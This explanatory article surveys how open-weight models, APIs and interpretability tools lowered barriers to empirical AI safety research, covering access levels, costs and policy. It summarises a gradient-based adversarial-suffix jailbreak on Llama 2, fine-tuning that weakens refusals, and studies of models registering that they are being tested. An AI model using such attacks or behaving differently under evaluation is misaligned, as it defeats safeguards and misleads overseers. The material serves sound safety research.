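# Open-weight models, APIs and interpretability tools as lowered barriers to empirical AI safety research

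## What a language-model safety experiment needs

Empirical AI safety research uses experiments on existing AI systems to find out how they go wrong and what prevents it. Much of it now concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Around 2020, hardly anyone outside a few large companies could experiment freely on the strongest models. Since about 2022, university groups and independent researchers have run many kinds of safety experiments, using models they download, models they pay to access over the internet, small models they train themselves, and free software for inspecting a model's internals.

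### How a transformer language model works

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural network design from 2017. The software cuts text into pieces called tokens. A short common word is usually one token, while a longer word may be several. For example, "computation" may become "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2023). Given some text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write a sentence, the software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

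*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a long series of additions. The model first looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, the list has 12,288 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 96 in GPT-3, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running total at each token's position the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) likens the stream to a communication channel, because every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, while the stream itself does no processing.

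A layer has two parts. The attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of what it finds there, and adds a transformed version to the stream. This is how "she" late in a paragraph can pick up information from a name near the beginning. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on one position at a time: it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result. Leaving out a rescaling step, a layer does this to the vector $x_i$ at position $i$:

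$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h \text{Attn}_h(x_1, \dots, x_i), \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these logits into probabilities that add up to one. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can split any logit into the direct contributions of individual heads and MLPs to see which of them pushed the model towards a particular word. This split leaves out indirect effects, since a head's output also changes what later layers compute.

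The numbers in these matrices start out random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model predicts each next token in a text, and the training program adjusts every number slightly in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens this way (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). A pretrained model continues text plausibly, but its continuations aren't necessarily helpful. Ajeya Cotra observed in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021) that GPT-3 had learned a great deal about illness but tended to answer health questions like a random internet user.

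Developers therefore train the model further, first on examples of good answers and then on feedback. In the classic form of feedback training, people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

### Weights, activations and kinds of release

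A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers learned in training. GPT-3 has 175 billion of them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes while processing a prompt, such as those in the residual stream, so they vary with the prompt. An API (application programming interface) lets a program send requests to a model running on the provider's computers and get text back, sometimes with token probabilities.

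An open-weight model, such as GPT-2, is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its training data and code are public. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, and usually with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. One example is GPT-NeoX-20B. The volunteer group EleutherAI released it in early 2022 with its code and with weights from across the training run, and had already published the training data. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as GPT-3, only through the provider's website or API.

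Usage is less consistent elsewhere. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, treat "open" and "open weights" as synonyms and keep "open source" for models that also have open code, documented training data and a permissive licence. In practice, the difference between open-weight and closed models matters most. In the 137 papers they examined that used closed models, researchers did almost nothing with the models except send prompts and read the answers.

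### What counts as a safety experiment

An empirical safety experiment runs or trains a model and measures something relevant to whether such models cause harm. Reasoning on paper about future systems may be useful, but it does not qualify. The line between safety experiments and ordinary product development is blurry. Cotra acknowledged this about her own proposal, since a profit-driven company would also try to make a model more useful to people.

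Some experiments test behaviour and need only a model's outputs, though it helps to know what produced them. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of models that Meta built to match GPT-3, and reports a test for social bias using the CrowS-Pairs benchmark. Each item is a pair of sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype about a group. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, so a model with no preference would score 50. The largest OPT model scored 69.5 and GPT-3 scored 67.2. For a related test of hate speech detection, Zhang and colleagues speculated that the GPT-3 API included safety controls that the original model lacked, but as outsiders they could not check.

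Other experiments examine a model's internal computation. Elhage and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, worked out what individual attention heads did in transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs. Some, which they named induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once, such a head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada". These heads formed only in models with at least two attention layers. Copying of this kind is some distance from any actual harm, but *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) comes closer. It traces the circuit behind a trigger that makes Gaperon, an open model with 32 layers, change language. A change of language is harmless in itself, but researchers could try the same methods on a trigger that switches off a model's refusals.

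In a training intervention, researchers change the model and measure the result. Cotra's main example was a 2020 OpenAI project that used human feedback to train models to summarise Reddit posts. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, so the project tested whether people's judgements could serve as the training signal. She thought a comparable paper would probably have appeared a year or so later without Paul Christiano, who led the project out of concern about long-term risk.

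### Four barriers for an outsider

Even after a model is published, some researchers may find it too expensive to run. Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, needs at least $200,000 worth of processors to run locally, according to Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *Beyond Release*, divides the obstacles that remain after release into resourcing, technical usability and utility. A slightly different division is more practical for planning an experiment: access to a model, computing, engineering effort and know-how.

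Access depended on which model a group wanted. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it feared people would use the model for disinformation. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* lists versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. Meanwhile, four chosen research organisations could study the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI released its code and weights on 5 November 2019, so anyone could then examine its internals.

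OpenAI (2020), by contrast, kept GPT-3's weights private and launched an API in private beta in June 2020. It gave three reasons: the income would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run such large models, and it could cut off a customer who misused the API but could not recall a published model. Its programme for academics drew tens of thousands of applicants but initially admitted only a very limited number, giving priority to work on fairness and representation. OpenAI removed the API's waiting list on 18 November 2021 but still kept the weights private.

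EleutherAI objected to this policy. In *Why release a large language model*, the group argued that important safety research, especially interpretability, needs the model itself, and that well-funded actors would build their own GPT-3 whatever OpenAI did. The second claim held up well. Less than two years after the API opened, Meta's OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on most of the tasks that Zhang and colleagues tried. That result does not show whether people who could never have built such a model would do harm with a free one.

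GPT-2 was a poor substitute for GPT-3 for some purposes. It was more than a hundred times smaller, and Brown and colleagues found that the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt grew strongly with size. Researchers on the waiting list for GPT-3 therefore could not study that ability at full strength. Access remained a problem after the waiting list ended, and the researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed in 2023 were still dropping projects because they lacked access to suitable models.

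Training a rival to GPT-3 took too much computing for a small group. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the training cost of GPT-3 as 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. Meta trained OPT on 992 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computation), each performing up to 147 trillion operations a second. At that rate, a single GPU would need about 68 years to train GPT-3 and about six months to train the version with 1.3 billion parameters. Even OpenAI judged retraining GPT-3 too expensive when its researchers found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, so they estimated the effect on the test results instead.

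Running a trained model costs far less than training one, but the hardware still needs enough memory to hold it. At two bytes per weight, the full GPT-2 takes up about 3 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card. GPT-3 would take up 350 gigabytes, more than four of Meta's 80-gigabyte GPUs could hold. The API removed the need for this hardware but charged for use. EleutherAI's *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) tests GPT-3 only on prompts without examples, because the group could not afford the longer prompts that examples require.

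Outsiders can easily underestimate the engineering that large language models require. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 compared models of this size to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different skills. During the two months Meta spent training OPT, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts, and the team changed settings mid-run whenever training became unstable. Groups that only wanted to use somebody else's model avoided most of this work, but not all of it. EleutherAI tried to include Megatron-11B, a published model, in its comparisons and gave up because the released code did not work.

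Know-how was scarce in 2020, though scarcer in some areas than others. Researchers who wanted to look inside language models had little earlier work to learn from. At the end of 2021, Elhage and colleagues knew of no earlier project that had tried to reverse-engineer language models as others had done with vision models, and their own work had made little headway with MLPs. Cotra wrote that work on aligning large models had only just become possible, mostly inside companies, and that few organisations offered jobs in it.

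The skills seem to have been learnable. Cotra guessed that a capable generalist with a software background could retrain in six to twelve months, and EleutherAI is some evidence for her view. Its early members were mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI* (2022). They went from a plan in July 2020 to a 20-billion-parameter model in under two years, using computing power that a cloud company provided. Judging which experiments are worth running is harder to learn, and Cotra expected lead researchers to provide that judgment.

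### Two questions

Each of these barriers has since been lowered by releases such as Meta's LLaMA models from 2023 onwards, cheaper API access, and free software that does much of the engineering. What have small groups learned with these tools that they could not have learned before, and how reliable are the results?

The number of safety papers about language models has also grown steeply, and the tools may not explain all of the growth. One explanation is availability, meaning how easily a researcher can get the models, computing, software and know-how for an experiment. The other is scientific promise, meaning the reasons to expect that researchers will learn something from experiments on current models that helps make AI safe. Cotra noted in 2021 that the field had largely set its research agendas before researchers had access to any model that was better than people at tasks like giving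 advice. Such models then became easier to obtain and more worth studying at about the same time, so a rise in papers after a release does not by itself show which of the two drew researchers in.

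## Matching the question to the level of access

The level of access to a model determines which experiments are possible, so a researcher usually has to settle it first. Access ranges from using a chatbot to having the model's weights, training data and checkpoints, with several levels in between.

| Level of access | A safety question it can answer | A safety question it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
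| Chat window | Will the chatbot help an ordinary user with a dangerous request? | How often does one fixed version of the model do so? |
| API with sampling settings and token probabilities | How often does the model drop a correct answer when the user disagrees? | How easily can further training remove its refusals? |
| Fine-tuning API | Do a few harmful training examples weaken its refusals? | What changed inside the model when they did? |
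| Hosted access to internals | Do the activations distinguish true statements from false ones? | Can a new training method stop the model asserting falsehoods? |
| Downloaded weights | Does editing particular layers help the model resist prompts designed to get round its safety training? | Did a behaviour come from the pretraining data? |
| Weights with data and checkpoints | At what stage of training did a behaviour appear? | Does the same hold for the strongest closed models? |

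With hosted access, the researcher sends code to a computer that holds the model, and can read or change activations without downloading the model. NDIF, an American research facility, offers this for large open-weight models.

Even the two lowest levels of access, a chat website and an API, differ a good deal. Miller and colleagues describe a team that tested the mathematical abilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through the website because GPT-4 had no public API yet. The team could not find out which version it was testing or set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. An API lets a researcher fix such settings and repeat a prompt thousands of times. If the API also returns token probabilities, the researcher can read off how likely a short answer is instead of estimating it from samples.

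Researchers used an API to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on a handful of harmful examples, and the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of about 50,000 examples also made it somewhat less likely to refuse. API access was enough because they only needed to compare the model's answers before and after training.

Deeper access usually means a weaker model, which the table doesn't show. Miller and colleagues point out that the most capable models have been closed since GPT-2. In seven of the twelve interviews that Bucknall and Trager held in 2023, researchers brought up abilities that appear only in larger models. One wanted to study how models keep track of variables, for instance after a user says that x stands for a certain word. The open models of the time struggled with this, and the researcher doubted whether explaining how they did it was worthwhile.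 Open-weight models have improved greatly since then, but researchers still usually have to choose between deeper access and a more capable model.

### What researchers do with weights

Miller and colleagues at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied what access to model weights adds in practice. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers, about 550 in all. They kept the 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights.

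The 137 closed-model papers, in which researchers did little but prompt, came from a comparison set of about 200. Researchers used GPT-4 or Claude 3 in 129 of the 137 papers, and none fine-tuned either model. The other eight were included only because the team had searched for papers in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through the API.

They derived eight kinds of use from both sets. Many papers fall under more than one, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

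| Kind of use | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible without weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further on a chosen dataset | 67% | Partly |
| Examination | Study weights, activations or other internals | 27% | Barely |
| Compression | Make the model smaller or less precise | 27% | No |
| Modification | Change it in other ways, such as editing layers | 16% | No |
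| Continued pretraining | Add general knowledge from large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a text model to an image model | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Test how models run on different devices | 1% | No |
| Prompting | Send inputs and read outputs | Not counted | Yes |

The contrast between open and closed models partly results from the study's design. Miller and colleagues excluded papers in which researchers only prompted an open model, so the 67% is a share of papers whose experiments needed weights, and the share among all papers using open models must be lower. The study is good evidence that weights make more kinds of experiment possible, but it provides little evidence of how often researchers need them.

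About 87% of the 258 papers had at least one university author, and 50% had a company author. Universities publish more than companies do, which Miller and colleagues think is probably the main reason for the universities' large share. They give no comparable figure for the closed-model papers, so the 87% does not show that universities rely more on open models than on closed ones.

The sample has other limits. Selecting by citations favours older papers, and searching titles and abstracts misses papers that name their model only in the main text. The most recent papers are from 2024. Most are in computer science and AI, but the team did not select for safety research, and only some of the papers are about it.

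Bucknall and Trager's review is older and smaller, but it covers only safety. They classified 66 papers from 2020 to April 2023 by how the researchers got access to their models. Of these, 32 used a model built by the researchers or their employer, 22 used open models, six used an API and six mixed these routes. None of the 19 alignment papers (on making models behave as users want) or the 25 interpretability papers relied on an API alone, but five of the 15 evaluation papers did. The search began with the publications of five AI organisations, so the review probably overstates the share of work done inside companies. Among the 18 papers by academics, ten used open models and only one used a model its authors had built, so open models were nearly the only option for academics who wanted to do more than prompt.

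### The dispute over closed models

Some questions are about one particular closed model, so a substitute will not do. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) consider auditors, outsiders who check a specific system for risks. Black-box access lets auditors send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning, and grey-box access covers anything in between. They use "outside-the-box access" to mean information about how the developer built the system, such as training data, code and internal test results.

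Their main argument is that an auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. Testing can prove that a failure exists, but even many good answers prove little about the prompts nobody tried. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

White-box access lets a program search for dangerous prompts far more efficiently than by guessing, because gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the chance of a harmful output. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that safety training has only hidden, and activations may reveal what a model has picked up about its user. Suppose an auditor worries that a model tells conservatives and liberals what they want to hear. Casper and colleagues argue that if no classifier can identify the user's politics from the activations, this is stronger evidence against such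 flattery than any number of sample conversations. The strength of that evidence depends on the classifiers, though, since a better one might succeed where the others failed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box tests as the necessary minimum because they work on any system, whatever its internal design, and show how it behaves. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so the two positions differ less than they first appear to.

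The case for white-box access seems strongest for attacks and fine-tuning. Interpretability was less mature, and one researcher Bucknall and Trager interviewed was fairly confident that no existing approach could support firm claims about safety. Open models can also substitute for closed ones to some extent. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed as white-box attacks on open models.

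Bucknall and Trager proposed a compromise, a research API with more functions than the commercial one. Researchers would get token scores, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, old versions that stay available, sets of related models that differ in one respect, and information about how the developer trained each model. Without that information, researchers can misread a model's behaviour. In a widely read post, one writer attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had never had such training. The provider would give the most sensitive access only to the most trusted researchers. Bucknall and Trager left out access to weights and activations because these are sensitive and the methods that use them were still immature, so their proposal would have done little for interpretability.

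Companies object on grounds of security and intellectual property. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware and training data from its GPT-4 report, citing competition and safety. The worry has a technical basis, since outsiders have worked out details of a model's architecture from token probabilities alone and could approximately reconstruct the weights with full access to activations. An evaluator who finds a way around a model's safeguards also holds information that would be dangerous if it leaked.

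Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could run white-box tests through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. Contracts would bind the auditors to secrecy, and companies already run a larger risk whenever a rival hires one of their employees. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build an API that is both flexible and secure enough. Their proposal also suits a few contracted auditors better than many independent researchers, whom a company would struggle to vet.

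OpenAI's API has since added some of what Bucknall and Trager asked for. By June 2025 it offered three kinds of fine-tuning, though with few settings and no view of the internals. Progress has been slower for outside evaluators who test models before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that these evaluators often still had only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and treats 20 working days as adequate for most evaluations. Two outside groups had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise describes access to internals as highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion. Since even selected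 evaluators get so little access, an independent researcher who needs activations will probably need an open-weight model.

### Choosing a level for one question

A researcher can choose a level of access in four steps:

1. Write down what observation would answer the question.
2. Decide whether the answer has to be about one particular model.
3. Find the lowest level of access that allows the observation, since lower levels cost less and include more models.
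4. List other explanations for the result, and work out whether deeper access or a better control would rule them out.

One example is the question of whether a model knows that it is being tested. If a model behaved well only under test, black-box results would be misleading. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested. "Knows" could mean several things here, and each requires different observations.

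If evaluation awareness means that a model can tell a test from ordinary use, prompting is enough to measure it. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, 2026) had 37 open-weight models judge whether conversations came from a test or from real use. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a random test conversation as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The best model reached 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people, and 24 of the 37 did better than chance.

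Prompting can also show whether behaviour changes. Across 35 models, the average rate of complying with harmful requests was 18.0%. It fell to 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and to 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. The models were clearly sensitive to wording, but this pattern isn't what one would expect if they simply behaved better when tested.

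If "knows" means that the model registers the test internally, the researcher needs activations. Heidari and colleagues took 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other to an AI evaluator. At each layer $\ell$ they averaged the difference in the residual stream at the last token, $a_\ell$:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{i=1}^{16}\left(a_\ell(x_i^{\text{user}}) - a_\ell(x_i^{\text{evaluator}})\right)$$

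They then scored new prompts by how far their activations pointed along $v_\ell$. In all six open-weight models they studied, the score separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the score barely predicted which answers contained one. Pushing the activations towards the evaluator side made such signs more common in most of the models they tried. Most of these results could not have been found by reading the outputs alone.

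Researchers with deeper access still need good controls. Benchmark questions tend to be formatted differently from ordinary requests, and a classifier may detect only the format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) trained a classifier on the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and chat messages as real use. She then rewrote real requests in benchmark format, and the classifier labelled 94.5% of them as tests. When she trained it on both categories in both formats, that fell to 7.2%. The experiment needed one GPU. Heidari and colleagues built their direction from matched pairs, which avoids this problem in training, but they still tested it by comparing chats with benchmarks, so format may account for part of their result.

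Only a question about origins requires a fully open model. Heidari and colleagues used the published checkpoints of Olmo 3 and found that the pretrained model already separated tests from real use to some extent, and that training on example answers sharpened the distinction. An outsider studying a closed model can run the prompting experiments but would need the developer's help with the others.

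## Choosing an open-weight model and estimating the cost of running it

Researchers who need a model's weights now have many models to choose from. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish weights, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models by mid-2025. Many are altered copies of a much smaller number of originals.

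### How usable models became available

EleutherAI released GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, in June 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022. These releases let outsiders study the internals of models 4 and 13 times the size of GPT-2. Meng, Bau and colleagues, for example, used GPT-J to test a method for finding and rewriting a fact stored in a model's weights (*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, 2022).

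Two models of GPT-3's size followed later in 2022. Meta gave researchers the largest version of OPT on request. BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, let anyone download BLOOM, its 176-billion-parameter model. Few researchers could make much use of either model, because the weights alone took up about 350 gigabytes.

LLaMA, which Meta announced in February 2023, changed this because it was small for its ability. Meta trained models of 7 to 65 billion parameters on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as it took to train GPT-3. The 13-billion-parameter model beat GPT-3 on most of Meta's benchmarks and took up 26 gigabytes, so it fitted on one data-centre GPU. The licence allowed only non-commercial research, and Meta approved applicants case by case. About a week later, somebody leaked the weights through a file-sharing network. It is unclear how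 much the leak helped safety research, since academics could already apply for access, but it ended Meta's control over who had the model. Within weeks, university groups had turned LLaMA into chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna.

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that permitted most commercial use. It published both the pretrained model and a chat version with safety training, so researchers could compare the two or attack the safety training directly. Nine days later, Zou, Wang and colleagues published such an attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). They added a string of tokens to a harmful request and used gradients to find replacement tokens that made the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Repeating this hundreds of times produced near-gibberish strings that got Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat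 model to comply with most harmful requests, including ones the search had not used.

"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" reports that adversarial strings found using Vicuna also worked on GPT-3.5 most of the time and on GPT-4 about half the time, but almost never on Claude 2. Vicuna's training on conversations with ChatGPT may explain why OpenAI's models were more vulnerable. Nobody outside OpenAI could have searched for the strings on GPT-4, because the method needs gradients, which can't be computed without the model's weights.

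Later families each added something:

| Family | First release | What it added for safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | September 2023 | A strong 7-billion-parameter model with almost no licence restrictions |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | September 2023 | Later series in many sizes, so a group can repeat an experiment as models grow |
| Gemma (Google) | February 2024 | Ready-made sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, auxiliary networks meant to split activations into readable features |
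| Llama 3 | April 2024 | Better models at 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one of 405 billion that July |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | A strong reasoning model whose full written reasoning anyone could read |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | OpenAI's first open-weight language models since GPT-2, also with visible reasoning |

Older models stay in use for a long time. In 2026 Devbunova still used an 8-billion-parameter Llama, a size that dates from 2024, while Heidari and colleagues used the newer Olmo 3. A handful of papers can't show which families are most popular, and neither can the review by Miller and colleagues, because it capped the number of papers per family. In that review's sample, which favours older work, 49 papers required the weights of GPT-2 and 50 required those of Llama 3.

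### How far open models lag behind closed ones

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better. This test was lenient, because an open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring a higher score outright would make the lag six months.

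Narrower comparisons mostly give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu), as the leading open model. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Epoch AI suspects that developers of open models tune them more heavily for public tests. It also notes that companies with closed models hold back some of their best ones, so four months is probably too low.

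For a group with one GPU, the lag is longer still. In February 2026, Alibaba released a 35-billion-parameter model that just fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU. Its hosted form, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 143.4 of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scored 158.2. By this measure, a researcher using a model like this in spring 2026 was about a year behind.

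### Picking a model

The smallest model that reliably shows the behaviour is usually the best place to start, because rerunning an experiment after a mistake costs less with a smaller model. The result may not hold for larger models, so that needs to be tested separately.

Many model families come in a base version, which has only been through pretraining, and a chat version. Research on refusals or flattery mostly calls for the chat version. A base model suits a researcher who wants to know what pretraining alone produced, or who plans to add a behaviour without first undoing someone else's training. Prompts for chat models need special markers around each message, and leaving these out can change the results without causing an error.

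Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. With an open model, a researcher can read all of these steps, edit them partway through and let the model continue, to test whether the answer depends on them. Reasoning models can cost more to run because the reasoning may be many times longer than the answer.

Licences matter most when a group wants to publish an altered model or train another model on the outputs. Llama 2's licence, for example, forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models. Epoch AI lists Mistral 7B, gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V4-Pro as unrestricted, and Llama 2 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) as restricted. Enforcement is weak, and Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence prohibited it. Even so, a university's lawyers may care whether its researchers comply.

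It also helps to check that the research software supports a model before building a project around it. New models sometimes have unusual designs that interpretability libraries can't handle yet, so choosing an older Llama or Gemma may save weeks of programming. Researchers studying how training produced a behaviour can use fully open model families with training checkpoints, such as Olmo and EleutherAI's Pythia.

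### Memory and rental cost

The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits (two bytes) each, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs 16 gigabytes and a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140. Compressing the weights to 4 bits (half a byte) each reduces the larger model to 35 gigabytes.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 2 bytes | Weights at 4 bits |
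|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 18 GB |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 470 GB | 118 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 3,200 GB | 800 GB |

Most of the models that Miller and colleagues covered had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, so one GPU or a small cluster could run them. The strongest open models are now larger. Rong Zhihui (2026), in *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World*, puts Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max above 2 trillion parameters. At the size Rong gives for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that model would completely fill ten 80-gigabyte GPUs even at 4 bits per parameter.

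Compression changes the model slightly and may change its behaviour, so a careful group repeats part of the experiment at full precision. Some large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion of its 235 billion, which makes it much faster than its size suggests. All 235 billion must still be kept in memory, because the next token may need different parameters.

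The software needs further memory for the conversation itself. For every token so far, each layer stores vectors called keys and values, which the attention heads consult when processing later tokens. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and each stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers at two bytes apiece:

$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes per token}$$

A conversation of 8,000 tokens therefore takes about 1 gigabyte. Sixteen such conversations at once take about 17, slightly more than the weights.

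Interpretability work can also fill a disk quickly. The residual stream in this model has 4,096 numbers, so saving it after all 32 layers takes 262 kilobytes per token, or 262 gigabytes for a million tokens. Saving only the last token of 10,000 prompts takes less than 3 gigabytes.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much rewording a harmful request weakens an 8-billion-parameter chat model's refusals. She takes 500 requests, writes ten versions of each and samples ten answers per version. That makes 50,000 answers, or 20 million tokens at 400 tokens each. The cost is:

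$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{tokens}}{\text{tokens per second} \times 3600} \times \text{price per GPU-hour}$$

If an 80-gigabyte GPU produces 2,000 tokens a second when handling many conversations at once, and rents for $3 an hour, the run takes 2.8 hours and costs about $8. At about two operations per parameter per token, that speed requires 32 trillion operations a second, a little over a fifth of the 147 trillion that each of Meta's GPUs reached while training OPT. The $3 rent is a round number for illustration. Prices vary between companies and over time, so a project's budget should use a provider's current quote.

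The real bill will be higher, since failed runs and debugging might multiply it by five, to about $42. Even at twice the assumed rent, it would stay under $100. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about nine times the arithmetic, so a single clean run would cost roughly $73. If a reasoning model of the smaller size wrote 8,000 tokens before each answer, the run would cost about $175. Researchers usually have another model grade the 50,000 answers, which can easily cost more than producing them.

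Renting GPUs makes little sense for sending a few prompts to a very large open model. Companies such as Together and Fireworks host many of these models and charge by the token, but they generally give the researcher only the model's outputs.

### Where the next models will come from

Most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. In November and December 2025, seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face came from Chinese labs, according to a longform.social summary of USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. The supply of American open-weight models has been less steady. Meta offered Muse Spark, its main release of April 2026, only through an API. In October, however, the Chinese news outlet Caixin (2026) reported on a new open model from Meta, which the company called the strongest in America.

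Politicians in both countries may affect which models researchers can get. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warned that a model's behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The recommendations are not law, and such a ban would not affect most academic experiments, though it could apply to a university lab working under a federal contract, depending on the wording. The committees also want an American open-weight initiative. A bill to promote American open models was already advancing in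 Congress in September, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. According to Rong, the draft would restrict any model that has at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. However, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Caixin reports that future open releases could get automatic licences.

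As drafted, the rules therefore pose very little threat to open weights, and a change of policy is the larger risk. In July, Chinese officials discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

Governments cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. A researcher who keeps a copy and records the exact version can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can retire a closed model at any time.

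### The dispute over releasing weights

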